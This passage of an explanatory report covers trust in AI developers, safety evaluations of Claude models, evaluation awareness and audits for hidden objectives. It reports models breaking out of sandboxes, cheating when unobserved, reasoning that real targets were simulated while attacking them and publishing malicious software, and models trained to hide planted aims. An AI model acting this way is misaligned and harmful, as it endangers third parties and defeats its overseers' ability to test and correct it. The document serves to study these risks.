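The makers of the AI systems hardly featured in the experiments described so far. In surveys, people distinguish between AI and its makers. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports surveys from both sides of the Atlantic in which the public was wary of AI and trusted its makers even less. In YouGov polls of October 2026, three in five Britons said they were not fans of the big AI companies, according to Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026).

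Even so, ChatGPT alone has more than 700 million weekly users, according to a 2025 figure cited by Jones and colleagues. An experiment that changes only the named developer can show whether distrust of a company affects what people do with an answer, which a survey of attitudes can't.

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) ran an experiment with 403 American adults. Participants read about either "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. They then debated government surveillance or social media with the chatbot, which argued against their view. Both chatbots were in fact GPT-4o with the same instructions.

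Before the debate, participants gave the supposedly Chinese model lower scores for "human-like trust", which covers benevolence and integrity, but rated its competence the same. The debate then moved their opinions towards the chatbot's position by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the company's nationality made no detectable difference. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who could not recall the model's name and country afterwards, so the result cannot be explained by participants overlooking the label.

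One of the human-like trust questions was whether the model was likely to care about people's well-being. Participants' answers changed even though they had learned only who made the model and nothing about its behaviour. A questionnaire about an AI system may therefore partly measure what people think of its developer. The experiment doesn't show that people ignore the developer when more is at stake, since both companies were fictitious and nobody lost anything by changing their mind about social media.

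Warnings about bias had more effect in an experiment with ChatGPT under its real name. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists about a subject such as rent control. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the economists' view. Some had first read that its training data favoured the political party they opposed, and this made the conversation 23% less persuasive. Others also read about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. For them, the conversation was 28% less persuasive.

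The extra material about Altman made little difference. On the five-point scale for opinions, the two warnings differed by 0.07 points, well within the margin of error. The effect seems to have come from the claim about training data, which gives people a reason to doubt the answers themselves. A drawback of the warnings was that they also made participants less receptive to arguments that most economists accept.

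The source's name can matter more when people rate advice than when they act on it. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated the same AI-written advice almost half a standard deviation higher when it was labelled as an expert's than when it had no label.

### What following advice shows about trust

Trust and reliance often go together. In *Show me the evidence*, people who said they trusted the system more also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same figures but calls the attitude "subjective reliance" instead of trust, so researchers disagree about what such a questionnaire measures. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in the AI's competence was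 the only kind of trust that predicted reliance.

What people say about an AI system can also change without much change in its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. Labels warning of the flattery slightly lowered their trust but had little effect on how much the chatbot swayed them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants judged AI advisers more trustworthy than human ones, but they gave about the same amount to charity whether an AI, a person or nobody had advised them.

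People who follow advice may do so for reasons other than trust. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI system's output. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than their own first judgement. A trainee who looks again and sees a tumour is relying on her own judgement, but a count of changed answers would not distinguish her from one who simply deferred. When trainees changed only how confident they were, they mainly cited trust in the AI, which a study that recorded only their final grades would have missed.

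Other people follow advice they doubt, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes. A radiologist might do so because she is tired or expects more blame for wrongly overruling the AI than for agreeing with it. A hospital most needs to know whether her reliance on the AI tracks its accuracy. Her behaviour can show that it doesn't without showing why.

A radiologist's behaviour also doesn't show whether she trusts the suggestion itself, the tool, its maker or a regulator. Researchers can separate these by varying one and keeping the rest the same, as Liu and colleagues did with the developer's nationality. To test trust in auditors, researchers could show two groups of radiologists identical suggestions and tell only one group that an outside body had certified the tool.

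## Safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 and what they show about its dispositions

Suppose an IT manager wants an AI agent to maintain her company's servers unsupervised overnight. She can't check each action in advance, so she needs to know the model's dispositions, such as what it tends to do when it can't finish a task within the limits she has set. Developers use safety evaluations to look for evidence of these dispositions.

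She might choose Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Because the model is the same, tests of one are evidence about the other, although Fable's safeguards may block some of what the model tries to do.

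### Test results and the risk rating

AI agents often work in a sandbox, closed off from other files and computers. For one test, Anthropic weakened the sandbox and counted how often the model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

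The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small for the manager to tell which model is safer. The fall from 39% is large, and a lack of skill is unlikely to explain it. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model is also better at finding security flaws. If the manager's agent came across a similar gap in its limits every night and behaved as it did in the test, Mythos 5.2 would go through it about once a month and Mythos 5 about 12 times a month.

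Anthropic also tested the model's honesty, its response to impossible tasks and its willingness to publish harmful software, among many other things. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews these results from the system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model.

Anthropic rated Mythos 5.2's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as "low". Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, but he calls ratings of this kind "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call. The rating is a step worse than the "very low" that Anthropic gave Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5.2 left the sandbox far less often. Anthropic moved the rating to "low" when it released Mythos 5.1, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about how its models behave. The rating therefore depends on how much Anthropic trusts its tests as well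 as on the scores.

### How often the model suspected a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

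Researchers call this evaluation awareness. AISI had already described it as an important limitation of its tests of earlier Claude models. If a model behaves well because it thinks researchers are watching, its test results are a poor guide to what it will do on the manager's servers at night. Police would have the same problem if they estimated how fast people drive by measuring speeds beside a clearly marked speed camera.

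A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore examined the model's internal activity during an automated audit and had another model score the results. In 43% of the transcripts, the score indicated that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. This is a serious omission, because the manager can't tell from the 43% whether the model behaved better, worse or just differently in those tests than it would have otherwise.

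### The identifiability argument

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the worry about evaluation awareness as a theorem, using the statistical concept of identifiability. A property is identifiable if different values of it would lead to different data. If two values lead to exactly the same data, collecting more of that data won't show which is correct.

The theorem needs some definitions:

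- A history, h, is a sequence of inputs to a model and its responses.
- An evaluation regime, E, is a finite test procedure. H_E is the finite set of histories that an evaluator can observe under it.
- A hypothesis, θ, specifies how the model would behave in every possible history, tested or not. It is a complete description of the model's disposition.
- The policy π_θ(a | h, z) is the probability that a model with disposition θ takes action a after history h, given some extra information z.
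- A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal, Z(E), that carries information about the test. The signal could be a phrase in the instructions or a typical format.
- Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under E if they give every possible set of test results the same probability. A hypothesis is verifiable under E only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it.

Santos-Grueiro then makes three assumptions:

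1. The evaluator observes behaviour only in the finite set H_E.
2. The possible dispositions include some whose behaviour can depend on z.
3. Two different dispositions behave identically throughout H_E but differently somewhere outside it.

Therefore, no test under E can distinguish these two dispositions. The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of its inputs and responses, averaged over the signals that the model might receive. The evaluator chooses the inputs, so their probabilities don't depend on the model's disposition. The probabilities of the responses are the same for both dispositions by assumption 3. Every record is therefore equally likely under both, and repeating the test would not help.

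Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to get past lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in every test layout, but in only half of the layouts that represent real use. One agent always avoids the lava. The other takes the safe path if it detects many guardrails and a risky shortcut if it doesn't. In 100,000 test episodes, the safe agent failed 9 times and the shortcut-taker 8. In 100,000 episodes of real use, the safe agent failed 24 times and the shortcut-taker 48,381. The shortcut-taker only reacts to guardrails, and it neither knows that it is being tested nor wishes to deceive anyone.

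Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give the label "refuse" when its instructions marked an evaluation and "comply" when they marked real use. It did this perfectly on new prompts, so an evaluator who used only the evaluation wording would have seen a model that always refused. But when he reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and in about two thirds of cases it gave no valid label. The experiment shows that a language model can have a disposition of this kind, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training produces one, because he deliberately trained the model to have it.

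### What the theorem leaves standing

The argument depends mostly on assumption 3. Anyone who accepts that two dispositions match in every test and differ elsewhere has almost accepted the conclusion, and the same could be said of any finite test. For example, a driving test can't distinguish a careful driver from one who is careful except on roads the test never uses.

Evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that it is being tested, makes the gap between tests and real use harder to close. An evaluator can usually narrow that gap by copying real tasks. For example, a driver could take her test on the roads she will actually use. This may not work for an AI agent, because the agent could handle the same task differently once the signs of a test are gone.

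Santos-Grueiro stresses that tests still have value despite the theorem. They can find faults and show how a model behaves under the conditions tested. He calls good results necessary but insufficient evidence of alignment. The theorem doesn't show how likely a two-faced disposition is. Two explanations can fit the same results even if one is a thousand times more probable than the other. Evidence about a model's training, internal workings or record in real use may help to decide between them.

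He also derives a limit of √(2I) on how much the probability of any action can differ between tests and real use, where I measures how much the model's surroundings reveal about which of the two it is in. If the available cues let a model guess correctly 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and the difference is at most about 10 percentage points. If it can guess correctly 75% of the time, the limit rises to about 51 points. So evaluators can make their results more informative by removing cues, even if the model keeps looking for them.

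### How much a pass is worth

The size of the problem depends on how often a model with a bad disposition would recognise a test. Suppose the manager is considering 1,000 models, of which 100 have a bad disposition. Suppose also that good models pass every test, while bad models pass every test they recognise and fail half of the others.

If the 100 bad models never recognise the test, 50 of them pass it, along with all 900 good ones. The chance that a passing model is bad is then 50 out of 950, or 5.3%, down from 10% before the test. If bad models recognise the test 96% of the time, 96 of them pass for that reason and 2 of the other 4 pass by luck. The chance is then 98 out of 998, or 9.8%, so the manager has learned almost nothing.

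More tests help if a model recognises each one independently. A bad model then has a 98% chance of passing each test and a 67% chance of passing 20 in a row, so 67 of the 967 models that pass all 20 are bad, or 6.9%. But if a model recognises either all the tests or none of them, 96 of the bad models pass everything, and the other 4 almost certainly fail at least one test. The chance that a model that passes is bad is then 96 out of 996, or 9.6%, and adding more tests doesn't lower it.

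| How a bad model recognises tests | After 1 pass | After 20 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.3% | about 1 in 9 million | almost 0 |
| 96% chance on each test, independently | 9.8% | 6.9% | 1.5% |
| 96% chance of recognising the whole suite | 9.8% | 9.6% | 9.6% |

Tests from one team often share software, format and writing style, so a model that recognises one will probably recognise others. The manager might therefore learn more from 20 tests by 20 unrelated teams than from 1,000 by a single team.

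### From suspicion to behaviour

This example assumes a 96% chance that a bad model recognises a test and hides its disposition. AISI's 96% measures only how often Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. If a bad model hid its disposition in only half of the tests it recognised, its chance of passing a test would fall from 98% to 74%, and 20 independent passes would reduce the manager's 10% to about 0.03%.

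A high rate of suspicion in tests is worrying mainly if the rate in real use is much lower. If Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96% of real tasks, its suspicion would be no evidence that it was in a test, and it couldn't use that suspicion to behave well only in tests.

Research on whether models act on their suspicions that they are being tested gives mixed results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that put on good behaviour for evaluators would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its results, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed them a lot. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose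 moved the results in opposite directions.

Fable 5.2 responded much more strongly to a mention of testing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task not designed as a trap, and peralice had the impression that it lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. This looks like the pattern that Santos-Grueiro describes, but peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

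The OpenAI results suggest another explanation for some alarming test results. A model is "scheming" if it secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. A model that seems to be scheming in a test may instead be breaking the rules because it has guessed that the researchers want to see whether it can. If so, the failure is evidence of a wish to meet expectations rather than a hidden goal. Hsu and Arnesen didn't test for scheming, so this is only a possibility. It would also only partly reassure the manager, because an agent that wrongly guesses what she expects could still damage her servers.

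Failures remain informative even when passes are not. Suppose good models also fail 1 test in 100 by accident, and bad ones behave as before, recognising and gaming 96% of tests. One pass then lowers the manager's probability that the model is bad from 10% to 9.9%, while one failure raises it to 18%. For the same reason, the 39% sandbox result is stronger evidence about Mythos 5 than the 3.1% is about Mythos 5.2. Failure counts may also be too low. AISI treats its counts of attempted cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some attempts.

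### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

The identifiability argument is most worrying for models that behave better when they suspect a test. In 2026 some Claude models did real harm while describing the internet as part of a test.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside firm. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Mythos 5 published malicious software there and got into a security company's live database. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

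Earlier tests hadn't prepared Anthropic for these incidents. Before they came to light, it had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and better than that of most earlier Claude models. It knew that Mythos 5 was sometimes reckless in pursuing a user's goals, but not how far this could go. It had never tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted limits, so they could pass the earlier tests without deceiving anyone.

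Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It withdrew that judgement in its September assessment. Anthropic had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded that the systems were real at only about 1% of its steps.

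Anthropic also replayed the incident with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the target was real made it more likely to admit that possibility, which it did in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When a message told it outright that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one instead.

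Anthropic concludes that the model had two bad dispositions, biased reasoning and recklessness. It interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and it tended to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. The replays support this conclusion better than the model's own statements could, because they show what it did when the evidence changed. They are still imperfect evidence, because each replay began partway through a run that had already gone wrong and Anthropic relied on other AI models to classify many of the results.

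These dispositions would matter on the manager's servers too, although Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to attack anything. Reminding Mythos 5 to stay within the permitted systems stopped it at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of the night would be a weak safeguard against a model like this, so the manager should also block access to anything the agent doesn't need.

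The other models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. In replays, more evidence that the company was real only reduced how often the model engaged with the system from 69% to about 67%. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the system. A direct message from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore responded much more to explicit limits than to the possibility of harm.

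An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but in replays of the same moment it backed off only about 5.5% of the time, so a single good decision is weak evidence of a good disposition. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times but couldn't because the command for doing so didn't work.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models tried to hide their actions, coordinate with others or pursue goals beyond the task. The incidents therefore give little reason to suspect scheming, but they are good evidence that a model without hidden goals can still do serious harm to complete an assigned task.

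### Whether newer models have improved

Anthropic tested newer models in simulated versions of the incidents. It also borrowed elements of other companies' incidents, including the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In a version of the cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

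The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. If the systems had been real, the models might have stopped, or they might have convinced themselves that the systems were simulated, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. Both dispositions fit the results, so the identifiability problem also arises when a model fails a test.

Research on a separate incident suggests that evaluators shouldn't dismiss such failures because the model "knew" that nobody would be hurt. During AISI's own tests of Mythos 5, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment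 Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

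The two organisations disagree about why newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether training had improved or the models were aware of being evaluated. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding more exercises in good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate. But a model might recognise that test as well. Comparing similar decisions in tests and in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did for OpenAI's models, would give better evidence of whether the low rates for Mythos 5.2 will hold on the manager's servers.

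## A model trained with a hidden objective

Behavioural tests can't distinguish a good disposition from one that only looks good in tests. But two models that would behave differently in some situation must also differ internally, because identical models in identical circumstances have the same chance of taking each action. Researchers may therefore be able to find a bad disposition by examining a model's internal activity, or the data that shaped it, even if the model passes every test.

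In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of this idea, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it.

The hidden objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. Reward models make mistakes, which a language model can learn to exploit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired this objective in two stages. The model first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice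 to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

The model now had dozens of odd habits that all served one objective, which was to get high scores from reward models. To win, a team had to identify that objective, not just notice a habit such as the chocolate.

According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of the teams had the model's weights (its trained parameters) and a sample of its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth team could use the model only through an API, as a customer would, and failed despite extensive efforts.

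A customer would therefore have had little chance of finding this aim by talking to the model. The contest doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both. Later experiments on the same model suggest that the data mattered a lot. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, gave the task to AI agents and found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount, the main interpretability tool helped only when its builders used the hidden-aim model's own training data. When they built it from text without the invented documents, the agents failed, so the tool may have been little more than a complicated way of searching those documents.

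### Probes, sparse autoencoders and data searches

As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers called an activation. A probe is a formula that detects one concept from these numbers. To build a probe for deception, a researcher records activations from honest and deceptive text and finds the formula's weights that best separate the two groups. If activations had only two numbers, the probe might be 2 × (first number) − (second number), and a result above zero would count as deceptive.

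A high probe score shows that an activation resembles those in the deceptive examples, but the resemblance may have another cause. In a UK AI Security Institute experiment, harmless habits such as overusing double negatives could set off deception probes (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Even a correct reading may not identify what drives the behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off planted behaviours in 16 models by pushing their activations along a direction taken from a probe, which worked no better than pushing in random directions. If a probe finds nothing, the concept may still be present in another layer, or in a form that the researcher's examples didn't cover.

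A sparse autoencoder looks for many concepts at once. It learns a long list of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

activation ≈ a₁ × feature 1 + a₂ × feature 2 + …

Almost all the multipliers (a₁, a₂ and so on) are zero. The activation for a word in an omelette recipe might be 3 × "cooking" + 2 × "chocolate", plus a small remainder. A person or another AI model names each feature afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is strongest.

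When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI auditors a sparse autoencoder built from general text, it showed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. Such a feature is evidence that the model represents a concept, but much weaker evidence of why the model acts as it does. It may also be an artefact of the method. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They compare this to a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. A researcher should therefore check that a finding disappears when she repeats the analysis on an untrained network.

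Failing to find a hidden objective with a sparse autoencoder is weak evidence that the model has none, because the autoencoder's list contains mainly concepts that were common in the text used to build it. A rare concept, such as a secret aim, may be missing from the list.

Auditors can also search the training data by meaning, so that a query about "reward models" finds passages on the subject that use other words. A match is good evidence of what the model was trained on, but not of what it learned to do. The documents in this case described 52 preferences but don't show which ones the model acts on.

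The value of an unsuccessful search depends on where the auditor looked. AI auditors with access to all the training data did worse than those with only the data from the first stage. The auditors with all the data assumed the problem had arisen in later training and searched mainly there, but the invented documents were in the earlier data. In other models there might be no such documents to find, since an aim can also develop without any specific data causing it.

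### Explanations in ordinary language

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a method that didn't depend on a fixed list of concepts or on the suspect training data. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training the pair reduces the average error

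‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. A text that left out most of what was in h would give a large error. The finished versions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an AI auditor using this tool found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read an explanation of the model's activations in which this was described as a known reward-model bias.

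The explanations also contain made-up claims. An auditor can check a claim about the text the model was reading, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that claims about the model's own processing are harder to verify, because the verbaliser is a full language model and can infer things that were not in the activation. In the hidden-aim experiment, the verbaliser began as a copy of the hidden-aim model, so it already contained some information about the Oxford paper, and its explanations may have drawn on that instead of the activations. If so, the auditor would still have succeeded, but the result would be weaker evidence that the tool can read an aim from activations.

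*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that a low error doesn't guarantee a true explanation. In small artificial tests, the two copies consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false statements from the verbaliser. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in their own system, because paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely increased the error. But a false statement can survive translation, so this check would miss some codes. More training doesn't reliably fix this either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that every auditing skill they measured improved early in training, but some later got worse.

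The method has also helped researchers study evaluation awareness, indicating that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. But on a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the method detected suspicion less often than the model openly wrote about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 places in each long response, and even the explanations from places right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it. Since the method can miss a thought that the model has written down, its failure to detect a hidden thought is poor evidence that there isn't one.

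### How much a null finding is worth

Researchers who deliberately train a hidden objective into a model can score an audit of it, because they know what the auditors should find. When auditors find nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether they missed something. Audits of models with planted objectives at least show how often the same methods miss an objective that is there.

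The July 2025 agents found the reward-model aim in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. The models had also been trained not to confess. An AI auditor that could only chat with them identified 35.5% of the behaviours. The best tool had another AI model write a variety of openings for the target to continue as plain text, which raised the rate to 58.0% without looking inside the models.

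Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models more strongly trained not to confess. Sometimes the auditor had the evidence but didn't understand it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

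Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that auditors never report one that isn't there. If they find nothing, the chance falls as follows:

| Audit | Planted aims or behaviours found | Chance of a hidden aim after a null finding |
|---|---|---|
| One AI agent, reward-model aim (2025) | 13% | 8.8% |
| Pooled AI agents, same aim (2025) | 42% | 6.1% |
| AuditBench, hardest models, average of all tools (2026) | 22.2% | 8.0% |
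| AuditBench, easiest models, best tool (2026) | 86.6% | 1.5% |

These AuditBench figures overstate how well the auditor would do in practice, because it could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. With a real model, nobody could tell it which guess was correct.

False alarms are also common. In the UK AI Security Institute's contest, a team had to decide which of five models were hiding their abilities. It caught one of the two that were but wrongly flagged the other three models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. After getting permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every model that had been hiding its abilities, but it was less useful for identifying them because the other models sometimes improved too. An auditor can't treat a positive finding as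 proof if the same methods often flag models that aren't hiding anything.

The contest is too small to give a reliable error rate, since it had only one team of auditors and ten models across a practice round and the final. Taylor and colleagues also warn against giving credit to methods that looked promising afterwards, when the researchers already knew the answers.

### Planted aims and unplanned ones

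A high score at finding planted aims may not carry over to aims that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues planted their behaviours with a little extra training, which tends to change a small and fairly readable part of a model. An aim that develops gradually over a long training run might leave traces throughout the model that could be harder to recognise. The auditor also knew that each model had a planted behaviour, whereas someone who audits a real model has to decide whether there is anything to find.

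Taylor and colleagues suggest, however, that models trained directly to underperform may sometimes be harder to catch than models that learn to do so by accident. A model that had to plan its deception might reveal it in its written reasoning, but one trained to underperform doesn't need to plan.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 gives some evidence about an unplanned problem. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Explanations of the model's activations showed a fixation on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

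This is a success, and the faulty data confirmed it independently. But the researchers had a visible symptom to investigate, an answer in the wrong language. A hidden aim might produce no symptom until it did harm, and until then auditors would have no particular activations to start from.

### Whether individual neurons are understandable

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a network, seemed impossible to interpret. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

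In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was largely mistaken. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and found that, in one open model, roughly 90% of these had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. On this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one idea and spread to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

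The percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, but other measurements support the general claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that describing a model's activity takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another open model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. An AI judge given a short description of a neuron could distinguish passages that would activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do mix concepts.

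In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. A neuron can respond to unrelated subjects and still add only one thing to the output. For example, one neuron makes the word "John" more likely whether the text is about a Gospel writer or John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

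If these results hold, auditors could study a model directly instead of first building a list of features that might lack the concept they need. That would remove one reason to distrust an audit that finds nothing. In a second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a model before and after extra training. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. On the simpler task of detecting harmful text, neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

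Understanding individual neurons is far from enough to understand a model's aims. Someone who knows that a neuron promotes the word "John" doesn't know whether the model is discussing the Bible or helping someone break into an email account. An aim would depend on many neurons working together, and the number involved grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed, for each piece of text, to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, although the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

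### Verification or one layer of evidence

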